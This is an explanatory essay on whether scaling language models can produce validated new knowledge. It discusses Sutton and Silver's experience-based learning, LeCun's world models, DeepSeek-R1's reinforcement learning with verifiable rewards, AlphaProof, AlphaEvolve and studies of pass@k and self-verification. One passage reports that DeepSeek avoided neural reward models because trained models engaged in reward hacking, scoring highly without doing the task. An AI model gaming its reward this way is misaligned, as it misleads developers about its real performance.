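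In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 episode of his podcast, Patel put a version of this objection to Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a reward. Patel took his example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live in the Arctic, people must know how to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat so it does not poison them. Nobody could work all this out alone by reasoning. Each generation copies its elders, perhaps with small adjustments, and the methods improve over centuries.

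Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Patel had argued earlier that researchers need to explain what sets people apart, since no other animal has gone to the moon or made semiconductors. Sutton had answered that understanding a squirrel would get them most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If AGI means the ability to do skilled human work, Patel's argument is stronger, because squirrels constantly test their beliefs but have never learned skills like metallurgy.

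The usual defence is that somebody in the chain must have done the testing. A thought experiment by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey complicates this. A schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good textbooks, and her pupils seem to gain knowledge that she doesn't have. A model that believes nothing might pass on knowledge in the same way. But the teacher adds nothing to what biologists found out, and if her textbooks were wrong, she probably wouldn't notice. An individual can rely on testimony instead of testing only if someone else has done the testing, and a system meant to discover new things about the world has to get its evidence from somebody who has observed it.

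### Learning from experience

Sutton makes his own case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay written with David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's game-playing programs. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They doubt that imitation can go much further, partly because good human data are running out and partly because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from the data. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without a similar connection to the world, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing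 human knowledge".

They propose four changes. An agent should have a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years, whereas today's models usually handle one conversation at a time and carry little into the next. It should act by running code, operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm, as well as through conversation. Its rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. And it should plan with a model of the world that it keeps correcting.

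Their argument depends mostly on the change to rewards. If an expert reads a cake recipe and scores it, the reward is what they call human prejudgement. If somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded. A person supplies the score in both cases, but only the eater has observed a result. An agent that learns from the expert can't get credit for a recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses, so the expert's judgement limits its performance, while one that learns from the eater can discover recipes no expert would have approved.

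Somebody still has to choose what to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns grounded signals into a single number according to the user's goal. A user who wants to get fitter might have an agent that learns from a mixture of heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user is unhappy with the results, that feedback changes the mixture. To decide between recommending a gym and a health podcast, the agent would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then compare the prediction with what happened and correct its model.

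Silver and Sutton require less contact with reality than their slogan suggests. For an agent that looks for stronger materials, they propose rewards based on measurements from a materials simulator. The simulator provides an external test, but not an empirical one, because it doesn't measure real materials. The agent would learn what the simulator's programmers believed about materials, including their mistakes.

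### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

Their main example of learning without human data is AlphaZero, which Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind published in full in 2018. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network full of random numbers. For any position, the network put out a probability for each legal move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before moving, the program ran about 800 simulated lines of play, concentrating on moves that looked promising. This search usually chose better moves than the network did unaided, so the program used the search's preferences, π, as the target for p. The real result of the game, z, was the target for v. Training reduced

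(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that kept the parameters from growing too large. The second part is the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses on the next token, except that the target comes from the program's own search and no human player is involved.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on some 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. A related experiment in Go tested the value of human examples more directly. The original AlphaGo was first trained on positions from human games. AlphaGo Zero used none, and it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

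Sutton told Patel that a belief counts as knowledge only if there is some way to check it, and that an agent can check whether an action was right only if it has a goal. He argued that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and no ground truth. He added that a model makes no prediction about how a person will respond to it. Patel objected that one can ask it what a user is likely to reply. Sutton replied that the model would answer, but it would not be surprised or change if the user replied differently. Patel later suggested that next-token prediction was the model's goal. Sutton said that wasn't a real goal, because predicting tokens does not influence what comes next.

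Sutton's claim that there is no ground truth goes too far, because pretraining text is full of conversations and the training program corrects the model whenever it predicts the wrong reply. His argument is more convincing about the period after training, when the model's parameters stay fixed however many of its predictions fail. It also applies best to a model that has had only pretraining. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that in mathematics they can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that the physical world was different because its consequences have to be learned.

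By the end, they disagreed about whether a pretrained model is a sensible place to start. Patel thought it was, since trial and error needs an agent that succeeds some of the time. Sutton replied with the history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which methods built on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He conceded that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle, and said he was speculating about why it had always turned out badly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more generous than calling them a dead end.

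AlphaZero is weaker evidence about the rest of the world than about games. The rules of chess determined exactly which position would follow each move, so the program could look ahead without error. They also settled the result of every game, so its successes and failures could be measured reliably. Nobody can give a program equivalent rules for running a hospital. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind never got from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a report on a Google DeepMind analysis of how AI might develop beyond AGI, notes that self-improvement can stall when the methods of evaluation are unreliable.

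DeepMind's next system, MuZero, gave up one of the two advantages because it had to learn for itself what would follow from each move. It matched AlphaZero at chess anyway, but it still received exact results from as many games as it needed. Patel relayed a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord that MuZero was a general recipe for training specialists, each of which could play only the game it had trained on. Sutton replied that its designers had not been aiming for one agent that could play every game. He then said that no current method is good at transferring what it learns from one situation to another, which rather supports Ord's worry.

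Learning from experience can also require an enormous amount of experience. A laboratory that needed ten minutes to test each metal bar would take more than 800 years to test 44 million. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the online AI publication Transformer, gives an example from driving. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while the article's author needed 50 hours of supervised driving in Florida to qualify for a driving test.

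### Predicting the effects of actions

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that in July he was still calling large language models a dead end. He argues that an intelligent agent has to plan, which means predicting the result of each possible action, and that text is a poor source of such predictions.

In 2024 LeCun supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of the time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about one-fiftieth as much. One objection is that each moment of vision looks much like the next, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn. LeCun answers that this repetition is what lets a system learn by prediction. Still,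 visual data can't be what makes people intelligent, because people who are blind from birth receive none and reason as well as anyone. They do move about and handle things, so their case doesn't count against LeCun's point about action.

Another of his arguments, that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, has held up poorly. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. But models that reason in writing do correct mistakes. Patel described them to Sutton as noticing that an approach to a maths problem was wrong and trying another.

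LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that tries to predict every pixel of a video has to guess where each leaf on a windy day will be, which is hopeless and mostly useless. JEPA first converts what it sees into a shorter list of numbers, and then predicts the list that will describe what comes next. When it also takes actions into account, training reduces the distance

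‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

where x is the present scene, a the action, y the scene that follows, E the encoder that produces the lists, and P the predictor. The encoder is free to leave out the leaves. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same list, which would make the distance zero, so designers add safeguards. One of these takes the list for y from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings with logs of the arm's movements. To carry out a task, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and compares them with an encoded picture of the goal. It picks the sequence that should end closest to the goal, makes the first movement, then looks again and replans. Transformer notes that it could move objects it had never seen before. Each new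 look is a small empirical test of the last prediction. A wrong prediction changes the next plan but not the model's parameters.

VentureBeat quotes LeCun as saying that, by construction, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That is true only if their predictions are right. A robot that wrongly predicts a glass will stay upright will choose the movement that knocks it over.

V-JEPA 2 also gives some support to the other side. Almost all of its training consisted of predicting recordings it had no part in making, and a few days' worth of robot data was enough to connect what it had learned to action. Companies build language models in much the same order, with a huge passive stage followed by a smaller active one, so the dispute with LeCun may be more about what to predict than whether to predict at scale. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling language models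 will stop working soon. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian account of the DeepMind analysis, by Tim Genewein, takes no side and reports that researchers have not agreed whether better versions of today's architectures could overcome their weaknesses in continual learning, world modelling and decision-making.

### Recent versions of the claim

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue against relying on scale. They describe a language model's output as a random walk through a graph of tokens, in which nothing distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but this "sharpens likelihood, not validity". People's judgement is slow and biased, they say, but it is continually tested against the world, other people and institutions. They think search tools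 and external memory make models more convincing without giving them more knowledge. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to warn users, but their description of a model as a random walk proves less than they suggest. Each step in the walk depends on everything written so far, so almost anything that produces text fits the description, including a careful scientist at a keyboard. Whether the process tracks the truth depends on where the probabilities come from. They are also too quick to dismiss tools. If a machine tests a piece of metal and adds its reading to a model's prompt, the result can change the probability of the right answer. They allow for this in passing when they say that external mechanisms can ground an output.

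Georgiev and Ivanov make a more modest claim in *The Epistemic Limits of Artificial General Intelligence*. They distinguish processing knowledge from producing validated new knowledge, and argue that even a very capable AI could not settle a dispute between theories that fit the existing data, because that takes new measurements. Their example, the interpretation of quantum mechanics, fits this argument poorly, because several of the competing interpretations predict the same results for every experiment, so new measurements could not decide between them. The dispute over what causes ulcers would be a better example, because experiments helped settle it.

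Georgiev and Ivanov consider the best counterargument, that future systems might improve themselves, coordinate with each other and act more and more in the physical world. They accept that the limit on what an AI can find out depends partly on how closely it is connected to that world, and they cite a system that already plans and carries out chemistry experiments with automated laboratory equipment. Their thesis is therefore about isolated systems, and few supporters of scaling would defend a permanently isolated one.

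*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), turns this idea into three proposed tests. The Wiener test would check whether a system can correct itself and create new empirical knowledge on its own. The Turing test, which here has little to do with passing as human in conversation, would check whether the system understands abstract concepts or has only memorised statistics. The Popper test would check whether it can form new hypotheses and verify or falsify them, by experiment or by logic. The book calls for a certified scientific body to run the tests but does not set out a procedure.

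Buchanan and colleagues use the Turing test for human-level intelligence and the Popper test for scientist-level intelligence. Under their scheme, a system could match ordinary human intelligence without being able to test a hypothesis, although it would still have to learn from new observations. Existing software can do parts of what the Popper test requires. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system named POPPER, in which language-model agents design experiments meant to falsify a hypothesis.

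### What the companies have shown

Silver now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners". By September, Ineffable was worth $5 billion and had given six recruits the title of cofounder, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Neither the valuation nor the computing contract shows that Silver's methods work outside games. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital says Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain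 uses.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is also at an early stage. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* quotes co-founder Michael Rabbat as saying that the company is still researching and building, and it has announced neither a product nor a timetable. Fortune (2026) says the near-term uses of world-model companies' technology are less obvious than those of AI coding tools.

Other developers have released working world models, but these mostly generate scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that turns text and images into video and three-dimensional environments, and can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs. The company reports that the model improves with more training compute and expects it to keep doing so, which is the scaling argument applied to pictures. In November a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes a scene and a description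 of an action and produces a video of what might happen next. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) gives the model's purpose as letting agents learn and plan without costly experiments in the real world. This could save an agent a lot of time, but the agent would be testing its plans against another model's predictions, which somebody would still have to check against the world.

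Odyssey, a Californian company, has published some of the more specific figures. According to Inc. Russia, the company's Odyssey-3 model scored 66.1 on a benchmark of physical behaviour in video when software picked the best of eight videos for each task, and averaged 63.37 over four runs without that selection. The company also says that robot arms controlled with the help of Odyssey-3 learned from a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations included none. If an outside laboratory reproduced this recovery, it would be good evidence that a model trained largely on recordings can help a machine correct its mistakes in the physical world.

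## The view that scaling can include the tests

The leading AI companies combine scaling with testing. They pretrain a model on text, then give it huge numbers of tasks that a computer can mark, and they put more computing power into both stages. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said he had held this hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It lists the few things he thinks matter, including computing power, plenty of varied data, and a training objective that keeps working as everything else grows. Such objectives include predicting the next token and reaching a goal.

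### How the marking works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the second stage in unusual detail. The company's researchers applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a model that had only been pretrained, without first training it on worked solutions. They named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, reasoning in writing before it answered. A program marked maths attempts by comparing the final answer with a stored one, and programming attempts by running the code on test cases. It also rewarded attempts that used the required format, but nothing marked the reasoning itself. The training program then adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

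The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward r gets a weight, called its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two pass and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43, so each pass gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes every token in the passing attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely, in proportion to those weights. If seven attempts had passed, each pass would have got +0.38 and the one failure −2.65, because the algorithm gives more weight to each attempt with the rarer result.

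If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy. But it doesn't identify which part of an attempt earned the reward, so if two mistakes cancel out, it reinforces both.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million marked attempts. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. In one response it wrote "Wait, wait" partway through and rechecked an equation.

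DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the trained model gets high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to be good at tasks such as writing, which no program can mark exactly. For those tasks, DeepSeek used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

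### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepSeek's method needs a stored answer or a set of test cases for every question, but AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, does not. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A language model first translated about a million problems from mathematical English into formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, using a network to suggest steps and a search modelled on AlphaZero's to explore where they led. The system was trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which helped it tackle harder statements. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because it could still learn from valid proofs of the resulting statements.

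At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. For difficult problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. This took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had nine hours in all. The method scaled both the computing power used for each answer and the number of tests.

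Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores it. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring function runs each new version, and a database keeps the promising ones as material for later proposals. The models' parameters stay fixed, so all the progress accumulates in the database. The loop closely resembles Campbell's scheme of variation, selection and retention, except that the variations are far from blind.

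AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous approach, which applied a 1969 method by Volker Strassen twice, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into a regular hexagon with sides of length 3.931, down from the previous best of 3.943. These are small advances, but nobody had written them down before, and anyone can check them. They show that a language model in a loop with an external test can produce validated knowledge that its training text did not contain, at least in mathematics and programming.

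### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this pattern in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, each check gives a score that closely tracks the solution's quality, and the scores rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. The hexagon problem has all five. People agree on what makes an alloy strong, and strength measurements can rank alloys, but checking is slow because somebody has to make the metal first. Some proposals are far harder to check than to make. Wei notes that anyone can suggest a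 diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

People can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or test cases. This helps explain why RLVR spread first through mathematics and programming, which already had large collections of both. Such preparation helps less with a question nobody has answered. For the hexagons, the programmers only had to specify what counts as a valid arrangement, but somebody would have to make new alloys before anyone could write an answer key for them.

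Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to mark. But researchers favour such benchmarks, as he acknowledges, so the record contains few hard-to-mark tasks for comparison. His second claim is also difficult to refute, because a defender could always say an unsolved task was unsolvable. It works better as a rule of thumb about where progress will come first. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check.

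### What Brockman and Amodei expect

OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks pretraining is at least as important when models also learn from tests. In 2026 remarks quoted by the trade publication R&D World, he said that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier", because a more capable model learns from its mistakes faster and needs to make fewer of them.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows why. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 99.2 per cent of the time, and almost all the computing power spent on that problem is wasted. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in ten, 57 per cent of groups will contain at least one success. Patel had made a similar point to Sutton. AlphaZero could start from random numbers because even random moves win some games of chess, but a random string of tokens practically never solves an equation.

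Brockman estimated that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected it to get there within a couple of years. He thought the system would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. He gave no calculation for the percentage, and OpenAI stands to gain if investors believe his estimate.

Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning scales the way pretraining did. On mathematics contests and a wide range of other tasks, he said, each doubling of training time improves performance by about the same amount. Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for this kind of training. He also objected, in the spirit of Sutton, that if models could learn as people do, companies wouldn't need to build special training environments to teach them Excel or web browsing.

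Amodei replied that the purpose is to get models to generalise, not to teach every skill separately. He recalled that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 did generalise, after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same to happen as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

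Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. He attributed half of the remaining doubt to possible disruptions such as a war over Taiwan. The other half, his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that emphasising verification suggested a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He said that if he turned out to be wrong, models would master everything verifiable but only part of the rest.

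He gave no figures for this generalisation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, mostly agrees with him but says that models often do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on. His examples also involve different difficulties, since a laboratory can test whether CRISPR cuts DNA in the right place, although not in seconds, while no instrument can measure whether a novel is good.

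### Does the training add anything new?

The case for scaling tests is much weaker if RLVR only helps a model find answers it could already have given. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is what current training does. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are right, the estimate for that problem is

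pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. It is the chance that k attempts picked at random include a correct one.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, if the original model solves each of two test problems in 2 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 is 2 per cent and its pass@256 is over 99 per cent. If training then raises the success rate to 80 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 40 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

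Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, on programming and on problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, 450 steps of training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent.

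They also compared which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a set of programming problems, the two models solved nearly the same ones, and the trained model solved only one that the original could not. The researchers then read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check whether the original had just been guessing. It had solved 25 of the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark of school mathematics, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning.

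Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did let the smaller model solve more problems than before. It raised pass@k at every k the researchers tried. They suggest that RLVR struggles because a language model chooses among vastly more sequences than a Go program does. The model therefore relies on its pretraining to find sensible ones, and seldom tries any that pretraining made unlikely.

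These results are strong evidence about the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but whether a model "could already produce" a solution depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it could produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. Pass@k also relies on an answer key. A user who gets 256 attempts from the original model, one of them right, still needs a way to find it. So even if RLVR adds no new solutions, it gives the model a tendency it lacked before to choose the right one.

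### Longer training and newer experiments

Yue and colleagues' own longest run was 450 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400, and they left open whether more training would change the result. A team at Nvidia led by Mingjie Liu soon reported a run of more than 2,000 steps, called ProRL, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On some puzzles it went from failing every attempt to nearly always succeeding, but on some mathematics tests, where it had started out strong, pass@k stayed flat or fell. This suggests that RLVR can improve a model most on tasks for which pretraining prepared it least. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported another long run, in which accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55 to 62 per cent soon after the researchers let the model write longer answers. However, a gain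 in average accuracy doesn't show whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute the explanation. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is practically 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

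They also followed the problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers then designed a method that concentrates training on problems with no successes yet. It gives each failure a reward of −1 and omits GRPO's averaging, so the model can learn to avoid failed attempts even when all eight attempts at a problem fail. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 53.3 per cent for the original model, 46.7 after GRPO and 63.3 with the new method.

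That contest has only 30 problems, so the new method's lead over the original model comes to three problems. On the other three benchmarks, the lead was less than half a percentage point. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it would fail 256 in a row about 77 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues have good evidence that the way developers train models causes some of the loss, but weaker evidence that training creates new abilities.

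Two other experiments found gains under particular conditions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to a partly pretrained model, but mostly raised pass@1 if the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to show whether the original model would catch up, since in Yue and colleagues' experiments it often did so only after tens or hundreds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues gave models solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from an outside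 teacher, so the result supports what Yue and colleagues said about distillation as much as it challenges what they said about RLVR.

The newest work suggests that "raising the odds" is too simple a description. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They first tried to get the same gain without training, using a sampling method that favours whole answers that already have a high probability under the original model, but it didn't help. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the original's. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain.

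Some of these substitutions were very small. The trained model often began with "Alright", and making the original model begin with that word alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The later substitutions contributed more, and rules for inserting words such as "Wait" could not replace them. So RLVR had changed a few decisions that redirected the whole answer, and the original model could write nearly all the rest. The hybrid also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, which again suggests that training had made the answers less varied.

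*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models doing arithmetic and concluded that RLVR changes which outputs they favour, not how they represent errors in their reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that RLVR without outside exploration can only exploit, preserve or lose the correct solutions a model already has, but that search and distillation can give it new ones. If so, the criticism applies more to systems that learn only from their own unassisted attempts than to AlphaProof, whose search can assemble proofs that its network would rarely write alone.

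### What this view takes from the other two

Supporters of this view no longer claim that predicting text is enough. DeepSeek's model scored 15.6 per cent on the AIME after pretraining, and reached 77.9 per cent only after millions of marked attempts. Silver and Sutton had argued that an agent must learn from the results of its actions, and the companies now spend heavily on this kind of learning. But they still start with a pretrained model, which Sutton thinks will prove a mistake, and they still expect general ability to come from more computing power and a broader range of tasks.

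They also use "test" more narrowly than Silver and Sutton do. A maths answer key records what somebody has already worked out, and training against it will reinforce any mistakes it contains. Lean needs no answer key, but it only checks whether a proof is valid, and AlphaEvolve can only improve what its scoring function measures. None of the systems described here observed the physical world during training, and none would detect that an alloy was weaker than expected unless somebody connected it to a laboratory.

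## Whether a model can check its own output

Yue and colleagues often found a right answer among a pretrained model's many attempts at a problem. The model itself may be able to pick it out, just as people often spot mistakes when they reread their own work. A model that did this reliably could choose its best answers, train on them and repeat the process. External tests, such as laboratory experiments, proof checkers and answer keys, would then be useful but not strictly necessary.

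### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks every answer, passing 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40 to 64 per cent. The gain of 24 percentage points is the generation-verification gap.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it formally. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the verifier, and J(f) the average score of f's answers, which here is just their accuracy. The verifier gives each answer y to a question x a weight, w(x, y), such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a filtered distribution f_w:

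f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(x, y)

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-checking, f and g are the same model.

If *a* is the share of right answers that pass and *b* is the share of wrong answers that pass, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*/*b*. In the example, the odds go from 2:3 to 16:9. A check that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate multiplies the odds by one, so the gap is zero however strict the check is. A check that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones lowers accuracy. No check can help with a question that the model gets wrong every time, because there is no right answer to keep.

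A model that is already 99 per cent accurate can gain only one more percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible, then average over the questions. The example above has a relative gap of 24/60, or 0.4.

### What early experiments found

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two mathematics benchmarks and judged each answer once. In one kind of check, the score was the probability the model gave the word "Correct". In others, the model explained its judgement before giving a mark, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

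Nearly all of these checks failed to help the smallest models, even though those models got some questions right. With some checks, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to this gap. This supports the view that scale is enough, since models might also gain the ability to check from pretraining. But the absolute gap showed no such trend, and better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the checker's pretraining compute and shrank with the generator's.

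A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a particular model. Checking a completed 4 × 4 sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, but most models solved no more puzzles when they filtered their own answers. Qwen-2's 7-billion-parameter version solved about 2 per cent with or without filtering, while the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 9 to 26 per cent. Wei's rule that AI will master whatever is easy to check is therefore safer to apply when a separate program does the checking than when the model does.

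Checking their own answers barely helped the models on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers through its own checks changed that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a fact either appeared in the model's training data or didn't, so asking the model to check adds little. Unlike a sudoku solution, a date of birth doesn't contain the information needed to check it.

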